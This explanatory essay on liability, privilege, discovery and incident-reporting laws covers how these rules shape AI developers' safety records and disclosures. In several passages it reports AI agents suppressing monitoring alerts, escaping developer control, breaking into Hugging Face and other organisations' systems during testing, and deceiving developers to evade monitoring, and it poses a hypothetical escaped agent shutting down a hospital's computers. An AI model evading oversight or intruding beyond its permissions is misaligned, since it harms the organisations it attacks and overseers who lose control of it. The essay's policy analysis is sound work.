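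The rule generally does not cover the investigation that led to the repair. In a 1986 case about a helicopter crash, a federal appeals court ruled that it did not protect the manufacturer's tests after the crash, as distinct from any repairs that followed. The rule also covers only changes made after the plaintiff's own injury. If another user died in September, his family could cite the August retraining as evidence that the developer already knew about the problem. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users is likely to face such a later lawsuit.

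California's version has a bigger gap, because the state's supreme court held in 1974 that it does not apply to strict-liability claims, which allege that a product was defective and don't require proof of carelessness. Many of the chatbot cases are in California's courts. They include three that Tech Justice Law (2026), a group representing plaintiffs, filed against OpenAI in San Francisco in October. One of the three is over the death of a 15-year-old.

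Lawyer-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice. If the vice-president asked the company's lawyer whether an early launch was legally risky, the parents normally can't see the question or the answer. But sending a routine test report to a lawyer doesn't make it privileged. The Supreme Court also confirmed in 1981 that privilege protects communications, not the facts in them, so the parents' lawyer can ask the red-teamer what the model did. The separate "work product" rule protects documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit, but usually not those it would have prepared anyway.

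| Evidence | Can the parents obtain it? | Can they use it in federal court to prove fault? |
|---|---|---|
| March test report | Yes | Yes |
| The same report, copied to a lawyer | Yes | Yes |
| Vice-president's request for legal advice | No | No |
| August investigation | Usually, unless the developer prepared it because of the expected lawsuit | Usually, if they obtain it |
| August retraining | Yes | No, though they can use it for other purposes |

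### Sending safety work through lawyers

Companies respond to these rules by having lawyers commission sensitive investigations. After a data breach in 2019, the bank Capital One had its outside law firm direct an investigation by the security company Mandiant. In 2020, a federal court nevertheless ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant for this kind of work and would have needed a similar report even without a lawsuit. It had also given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting firm.

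Other companies could conclude that they should show such reports to fewer people. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods drew on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others. They found that lawyers often told investigators to leave out recommendations, restricted who could read the findings, and sometimes advised against a written report at all. As a result, the engineers who have to prevent another breach may never read a full account of what happened. These descriptions of what people in the industry actually do are good evidence that liability changes conduct.

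An AI developer could handle the March test in the same way. A lawyer would commission it, five people would read the report, and the engineers would hear a summary by phone. A judge might still order the developer to produce the report, since a careful company tests its models before launch whether or not it expects a lawsuit. In that case, the developer would have withheld the full report from its own engineers without gaining any legal protection.

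Employees may also write less down without being told to. General Motors took about a decade to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch, which its compensation fund linked to 124 deaths. According to the company's own inquiry in 2014, some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any.

The best-documented accusation that lawyers narrowed safety research at a technology company concerns Meta. In September 2025, current and former employees gave Congress documents and alleged that Meta's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied the allegation and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in that part of its business since 2022.

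A judge in Washington, DC, made a related finding the next month, in the District's lawsuit over teenagers' mental health. She ruled that Meta could not use privilege to withhold certain messages in which its lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings, because privilege does not protect advice that furthers a crime or fraud. Meta replied that these were routine legal discussions and that nobody had deleted any findings. The ruling concerned research on social media and did not decide whether Meta had harmed anyone.

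### Suits that use AI safety records

AI developers' safety records have already appeared in several complaints. The parents in *Raine* cited the number of messages that OpenAI's moderation system had flagged. In November 2025, seven more suits alleged that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. OpenAI may have had good answers to those warnings, but the families would need discovery to find out. Some of what they find may also become public, as most of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats will under the judge's December order.

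Plaintiffs can use published research without waiting for discovery. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, arguing that its promises about safety were deceptive (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He cited OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts, and research it published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

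The research on supervision is useful to every developer, but a company whose lawyers vetted each paper for legal risk might not have published it. The risk did not stop OpenAI, which published both findings after it had been sued over Hugging Face and while California was investigating it. But its lawyers now have a concrete example to cite when other researchers want to publish bad news.

Regulators can also cite a company's disclosures in a lawsuit against it. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and that it answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies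 of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

If that is accurate, OpenAI was much less open with state investigators than in its public reports. Fear of liability is a plausible reason, though companies under investigation commonly dispute how much they must hand over. OpenAI's spokesman told Boone that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

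### Why OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in

The Hugging Face break-in is the best-known case of a developer disclosing an incident despite legal risk. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the attack. OpenAI's investigators linked the alert to the attack on 20 July, and the company disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

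According to California's complaint, however, OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. The difference matters in court because OpenAI's account implies that its monitoring worked, though too late to prevent the break-in, while the state's implies that the monitoring failed.

OpenAI took a real legal risk by disclosing the incident. One part of the federal computer-fraud act covers intentional unauthorised access that recklessly causes damage. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) argues that a company could plausibly be reckless if it disables a capable model's safeguards and tests it in an environment connected to outside networks. OpenAI had volunteered in its first statement that its models were running with reduced refusals. No court had decided how to judge intent when an AI system breaks in by itself, and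 an executive order in June had directed federal prosecutors to prioritise cases where AI is used to gain illegal access.

Hugging Face's chief executive has no plans to sue OpenAI, according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, but a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued in September. It alleges that OpenAI's staff caused the access to Hugging Face's systems "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", as quoted in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). The non-profit wants an injunction and says the incident forced it to divert its own work and resources. Lotz notes that a 2025 California law prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted on its own.

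In its suit, California calls OpenAI's practices a public nuisance and asks a judge to make the company change them and give up any profits from them. The state had already subpoenaed the company in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that regulators' inquiries increased as OpenAI revealed more incidents.

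OpenAI said it disclosed the incident in July to help defenders understand what had happened and what models could now do. But it also had little chance of keeping its role secret. Hugging Face had gone public, was reconstructing the attack, and had told law enforcement before anyone knew the source, according to an article on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' commentary. If investigators had traced the attack to OpenAI after weeks of silence, the company would have faced the same claims and also been accused of concealment. The July statement is therefore only modest evidence that developers disclose incidents despite the fear of lawsuits.

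OpenAI's August report is better evidence. The company had already admitted responsibility and could have stopped there, although Fortune (2026) described heavy pressure from security researchers and executives to publish more. OpenAI wrote that one of its teams had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, and that the managers who handled a security incident in early July had not understood its significance. Plaintiffs usually need months of discovery to learn this kind of thing. California's complaint now alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI also let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the models' behaviour and publish their own report. This is nearly the opposite of the secrecy that Schwarcz and colleagues found in computer security.

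Anthropic's disclosure is the best counterexample. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed records of its cybersecurity tests and found that its models had broken into three organisations' systems. Cohen and colleagues report that two of the three had not noticed. Anthropic could probably have kept those two incidents quiet for a long time, but it disclosed them within days of OpenAI's announcement. Meta has also disclosed that one of its models hacked another company during testing.

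These cases show that liability does not always prevent disclosure, but nobody outside the companies can count the incidents they did not disclose. Lotz cites reports of tens of thousands of other possible examples of problematic behaviour by AI agents. Many may be trivial, but the public has a detailed account of only a few.

### What medicine can tell AI developers

Doctors have long had to decide whether to disclose errors that could lead to lawsuits. A study by Thomas Gallagher and colleagues, published in 2006, surveyed 2,637 doctors in the United States and Canada. American doctors face more malpractice suits, but the two groups had similar attitudes to telling patients about errors. The researchers suspected that medical culture mattered more than the law. However, the survey measured attitudes, and doctors may disclose errors less often than they say they would.

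Disclosing errors may even reduce lawsuits. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about its errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims fell afterwards from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits from 2.1 to 0.75. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan for part of that time, so the programme may not explain the whole decline.

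Legal protection for candour has a weaker record. Many states prevent patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence. Benjamin McMichael, Lawrence Van Horn and Kip Viscusi found in 2019 that these laws did not reduce surgeons' risk of being sued and increased it for other doctors. An apology can alert a patient to an error, and the patient can then look for other evidence of it.

None of these studies measured AI companies, which have more reason than hospitals to fear disclosure. A hospital that admits an error usually tells one family, and can offer that family a settlement, while a developer that announces a flaw in a chatbot may be telling millions of possible plaintiffs and every state attorney general. But staying silent is also risky for a developer, because it has many employees who could leak the story.

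### The case for leaving records exposed

The General Motors scandal also shows that discovery can help expose dangerous products. The parents of Brooke Melton, who died in a 2010 crash, sued the company. An engineer working for their lawyer compared ignition switches from different years and found that GM had changed the part without changing its number. The lawyer then questioned GM's switch engineer about the change under oath. GM recalled the cars in 2014, after the lawsuit uncovered what regulators had missed. If the law had kept GM's engineering records secret, more people might have driven those cars for longer.

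Liability can also make companies more careful. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black studied five states that limited malpractice damages in the early 2000s and found that preventable harm to hospital patients generally increased afterward. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT a week after the *Raine* lawsuit. It may have been planning them already, but the timing suggests the suit at least made it act sooner.

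Safety staff gain from this exposure too. The red-teamer in March has no power to delay a launch, but the company's lawyer can warn the vice-president what a jury would think of someone who ignored her report. If the report could never reach a jury, the vice-president would have less reason to heed that warning. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to document each decision to reduce a model's safeguards, including the risks they considered and who approved it, because a documented analysis can also give the company an effective defence against a claim of recklessness.

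Making safety records secret would therefore help companies that ignore them as well as companies that act on them. Protecting only investigations done after an incident would do less damage. The developer could find out why the user died without producing evidence for the parents' lawsuit, and the parents could still show the jury the March report.

Courts could instead make internal records less important to a plaintiff's case. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model's behaviour closely resembles an intentional wrong or a crime, victims should be able to reach a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. A writer in Tech Policy Press would go further and treat advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity, like blasting with explosives, so that those responsible pay for the harm however careful they were. In the earlier example, if the award were $10 million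 with or without a report, testing would cut the expected cost from $1 million to $400,000, so the company would no longer save money by staying ignorant. Punitive damages would still depend on what the company knew. Developers would also pay in many cases they now win, so the companies that most want their records protected are unlikely to ask for this approach.

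## What protects those who report AI incidents?

California and New York keep AI developers' incident reports away from journalists and competitors, but neither state's law stops an injured person from demanding a copy in a lawsuit. Employees who report concerns are usually safest if they can show that a law was broken, but much of what worries AI safety staff is legal. Aviation and medicine have offered stronger protection for years, and several bills in Congress borrow from them.

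### How pilots report mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake about six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots but not other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA had NASA collect the reports instead. NASA has no power to punish pilots. Its staff can phone the sender for more details before they remove the names and return the part of the form that identifies the sender.

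When a pilot reports an incident to NASA, an FAA rule bars the FAA from using the report in enforcement. The FAA also waives the fine or suspension for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days and has had no violation in the past five years. If the FAA learns of the violation another way, it can still record it. Neither protection applies to accidents or crimes.

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and has recently received more than 8,000 a month. Some of the increase comes from airlines forwarding reports from their own programmes. The comparison is cleaner in Denmark, which in 2001 made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers and promised not to punish those who reported. The air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before, according to a 2004 report by an international aviation-safety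 working group. Denmark introduced the duty and the protection together, so the figures can't show which mattered more.

The NASA programme doesn't create a privilege that protects reports from disclosure in private lawsuits. A plaintiff would learn little from NASA's files, which are anonymous, but airlines also hold reports from their own programmes. Judges have disagreed about whether airlines must hand these over. A federal court in Florida gave partial protection to American Airlines' reports after a 1995 crash in Colombia, while a federal court in Kentucky ordered Comair to hand over its reports after a 2006 crash in Lexington.

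The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but does not regulate. Federal law bars any part of a Board report from being used as evidence in a suit for damages over the accident. In practice, the bar applies only to the Board's conclusions about the cause, and victims' families can use its investigators' factual reports. The Board publishes its conclusions, so a family's lawyer can read them and hire an expert to prove the same cause independently.

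### The patient-safety privilege

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects hospitals against private plaintiffs more directly. A hospital sends its reports and analysis of an error to a patient safety organisation, a body that meets federal conditions and collects such material from many hospitals. With narrow exceptions, nobody can obtain that material through discovery or use it in a civil, criminal or disciplinary case. The Act also bars the hospital from punishing an employee for reporting in good faith.

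The privilege does not cover medical charts, bills or other original records, or anything the hospital keeps separately from its safety reporting. If a nurse gives a patient ten times the right dose, the family can still get the chart showing the dose and question the nurse under oath, but they can't get the hospital's later analysis of why two similar vials were on the same shelf.

In 2017 Florida's supreme court ruled that the federal privilege for patient safety records did not cover incident reports that state law required a hospital to keep. AI developers could face a similar dispute if Congress protected their safety analysis of an incident that a state required them to report.

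There is little evidence that the 2005 act increased reporting. The health department's inspector general found in 2019 that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and nearly all of those found it valuable, but these findings do not show that staff report more errors. An earlier study by the same office found that hospitals' internal systems had captured only 14% of the harm to Medicare patients in October 2008, before the act's rules took effect. Staff often had not recognised the harm as something to report, which a privilege would not change.

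The 2015 cybersecurity sharing law protects companies from lawsuits over sharing threat data, but it has not reliably increased how much they share with the government.

### What AI developers must report

California's SB 53, the first American law to require AI incident reports from frontier developers, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

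| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Barred from use in court? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | California's Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority, such as the police, in the 24-hour cases | Exempt from public-records requests | No |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one occurred; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | New office in the state's financial regulator; a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | Exempt from public-records requests | No |
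| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets 2 to 15 days | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | No general bar |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incident | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | No general bar |

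The American entries come from the text of SB 53 in Counsel Stack, a legal database, and from a guide to the RAISE Act by IRMI, an insurance publisher. Both state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. A developer that trained an equally dangerous model with fewer operations would not have to report anything under either law.

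The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but most leading American developers have signed at least its safety chapter. Signatories must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure to the AI Office within two days, the code's shortest deadline, and serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights, within five days. The rules for high-risk systems matter less for now because EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone the main obligations to December 2027 or later.

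These laws mostly require reports after someone has been hurt. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face break-in apparently injured nobody, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report it on that ground. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer has 15 days to report, and lawyers could argue for much longer about whether the deception shows such a risk.

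California will soon provide the first evidence of how much developers report. Its emergency office must send the legislature an anonymised summary by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The office can also pass individual reports to legislators and the governor, though CalMatters (2025) notes that these may omit alleged trade secrets.

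### Secret from the public, open to a plaintiff

Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control and shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The developer sends California a one-page report within 15 days. Its engineers also write a 40-page analysis of what went wrong.

SB 53 exempts the report from the Public Records Act, so a journalist who asks the state for it gets nothing. But the exemption limits only what the government must release, and the patient's family can still sue the developer and demand its copy, along with earlier drafts, the 40-page analysis and the emails about it. Nothing in SB 53's reporting provisions prevents this, and the RAISE Act states that it does not limit existing rights or remedies.

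The developer therefore has a reason to make its report as short and vague as the law allows. SB 53 requires only a "short and plain statement" of the incident, so the developer can comply without revealing much about the cause. Such a report notifies the state of the incident but may not help other developers prevent a similar one.

Companies in Europe have less reason to worry about discovery, because most EU countries do not allow it as broadly as the United States does. A new product liability directive changes that slightly for products, including software, sold after 9 December 2026. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, subject to limits that protect trade secrets.

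### Employees who report

Employees can lose their jobs or their shares, which is a different risk from the one companies face. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns.

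Federal law already bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop someone from reporting a possible securities violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. These protections may not cover an engineer who thinks a new model could help someone make a pathogen, because there may be no violation to report.

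SB 53 partly fills this gap. A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Nor may it use a contract to prevent the report. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell the employee each month what they have done about the report.

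The law covers only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An accountant who overhears that the company is hiding a break-in might not qualify, and a contractor might not either. The law also defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so an engineer worried that a chatbot will encourage a few vulnerable users to kill themselves would have to rely on other laws.

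Morrison Foerster notes that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, but New York's general labour law already protects private employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger breaks no law. In the EU, the whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to reduce serious risks, so ignoring a danger may itself be a breach.

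The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would set a national rule. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May with support from both parties. Sayidali and colleagues prefer it to SB 53 because it would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger is not catastrophic. The bill would also stop developers from forcing retaliation claims into private arbitration. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, lists 22 groups in favour.

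In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly identical protections that also covered contractors. By early December there was no public sign that Congress had passed either version.

Even under a good statute, employees who claim retaliation must show why the company fired them. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objection. SB 53 makes retaliation claims easier to win because the employee has to show only that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

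A whistleblower's report gives victims another source of evidence, so protecting employees does not raise the same concern as protecting companies' records. The main objection is that an employee could leak something dangerous, such as a working jailbreak. Protecting only confidential reports to officials or managers reduces that risk, but it leaves employees who go to the press after officials ignore them unprotected.

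### Voluntary reports, modelled on aviation

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the Secure A.I. Development Act in July 2026. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) describes the bill's voluntary reporting system as modelled on aviation's. Companies, researchers and civil society groups could send reports to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which would publish a database of incidents without naming the people affected. The bill covers events that materially increase the risk of harm, including many near misses.

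The resemblance to aviation is limited. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) would exempt reports from public-records laws and preserve any existing privilege, but its reporting section does not protect them from discovery in lawsuits or use in enforcement. NIST would also be a less neutral recipient than NASA, because the bill would also have it refer developers to the attorney general if they released a frontier model without first giving the National Security Agency access. Developers might therefore hesitate to report incidents to NIST.

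Victims would lose little under the bill, since they could still demand the developer's records. For the same reason, it would do little for a company that fears being sued. It would be more useful to academics and to businesses that use AI, who often see failures but have less to lose by reporting them. The bill was still in committee when PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th) Legislative Design* recorded its status.

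A narrower proposal is a centre for sharing information about AI threats, which the White House's AI Action Plan called for in July 2025. It would be modelled on the centres through which banks and power companies warn each other about hackers. Warner's bill would create a related pilot programme of at least three years, in which the National Security Agency would share intelligence with AI companies that supply the federal government. Such warnings contain details like an attacker's network address or the method used to steal a model's weights. An injured customer would need little of this, and the company would still have its original logs. But a centre that deals with foreign hackers would probably not hear about a chatbot that gave a suicidal user dangerous advice.

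### Compulsory reports that courts can't use

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced a stronger bill in June 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require developers of designated models to report serious incidents and dangerous capabilities to the Commerce Department within seven days. These include a model trying to evade human oversight, the theft of its weights, and an ability to help people make weapons. The department would have to inform congressional leaders within 48 hours of receiving a report of an imminent or continuing danger. A developer that did not report could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day.

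The bill also covers likely harm that only luck or someone other than the developer prevented. For example, a developer would have to report that an attacker gave up one step short of a working weapon. If the developer's own safeguards stopped the attacker, the near-miss clause would not apply, although another clause might. The near-miss clause therefore leaves out some useful cases, because other developers could learn from a safeguard that worked just in time.

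In return for reporting, developers would get protection that the state laws lack. Nobody could obtain the report through discovery or use it against the developer in a civil, criminal or administrative case. The same would apply to anything created "for the sole purpose" of preparing the report. These protections closely follow a 2022 federal law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure companies.

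The bill would also bar federal, state and local governments from using the information in a report to regulate the developer or take enforcement action, except under the bill itself. They could still use it to respond to a danger. The developer could still be held liable if someone proved the case with information obtained independently of the report. Suppose California learned of an escaped agent from a developer's report and then subpoenaed the logs. The developer would argue that the state had used the report to bring its case, and the state would have to show that it had another source, such as a complaint from the hospital. Congress could avoid this dispute by stating that investigators may use a report to find other evidence.

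The table shows what the dead patient's family could probably obtain in the hospital example. The last column is for a hypothetical law for AI developers, copied from the 2005 patient-safety act.

| Material | SB 53 | Moran's bill | AI version of the patient-safety act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's report to the government | Yes | No | Probably, if another law required it |
| The engineers' 40-page analysis | Yes | Yes, because they also wrote it to fix the fault | No, if they prepared it for a safety organisation |
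| Logs of what the agent did | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety tests from before the incident | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Moran's bill would therefore hide less from the family than its broad wording suggests. It would also do less to encourage a frank analysis, because the jury would still see it unless the developer's lawyers could protect it another way.

### OpenAI's blueprint and the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 OpenAI asked Congress to turn the main elements of the state laws into a national framework and override state rules on the same risks. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) called for mandatory incident reports, whistleblower protections, and "legal certainty" for developers that share what they learn from incidents. It did not propose a privilege against discovery, and it opposed "blanket safe harbors from responsibility".

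This proposal is better than Moran's bill on the victims' objection, though partly because it specifies so little. Khan (2026), in a commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that a reporting duty needs a defined threshold, a deadline, a recipient and rules on confidentiality. She notes that the 2022 law on cyber incidents, after four years, still has no settled definition of a reportable incident.

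The blueprint's duty would apply to incidents "involving deployed models". It might therefore have missed the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test.

The July version of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would probably have covered it. The bill defined a critical safety incident to include any loss of control over a frontier model, whether or not anyone is hurt. Every developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to report incidents, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Congress has not passed it.

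Other legislators have proposed removing liability in exchange for disclosure. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would protect AI developers from some lawsuits over errors that doctors, lawyers and other professionals make when using their products. To qualify, a developer would have to publish how its model works and where it fails, and keep that information current. A victim could then read about the flaw but might be unable to sue the developer over it, which is the opposite of how a privilege works. The victim could still sue the professional, so the exchange is more reasonable for a hospital's diagnostic tool than for a chatbot that people use alone. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports on a draft House bill from Democrats that would instead make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers.

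### Shielding the analysis but not the facts

Rules in both aviation and medicine are meant to protect the explanation of an accident while leaving the evidence available. In the hospital example, this approach would shield the engineers' conclusions about why the agent escaped. The family could still get the agent's logs, the alerts staff received, the tests from before the incident, and testimony from the people who decided to keep the agent running.

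The case for this compromise depends on whether the company would have written the analysis without it. Lawyers sometimes tell engineers to write nothing down after a data breach. If they would have done the same here, the compromise takes nothing from the family, and other hospitals get the repair. But if the company would have written the same 40 pages anyway, the family loses its best guide to the evidence.

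The compromise is also harder to apply to AI. After a plane crash, investigators can examine the wreckage, and a patient's chart exists because the hospital needed it for treatment. An AI developer may delete its logs within 30 days, possibly before the family knows about the incident. Even if the logs survive, finding the 50 relevant actions among ten million can take weeks of expert work, and the developer could claim that its list of those actions is protected analysis. It might also have retired the model, so nobody else could repeat the test.

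A privilege for AI developers would therefore need to come with duties. A developer would have to preserve the logs and a working copy of the model as soon as it discovered an incident. It would also have to give victims a factual account listing the system's relevant actions and when it took them, but its engineers' opinions about the cause would stay confidential. Congress could have an independent board investigate the worst incidents and publish its conclusions, as it does for plane crashes. Victims couldn't present those conclusions to a jury, but they would know which engineers to question.
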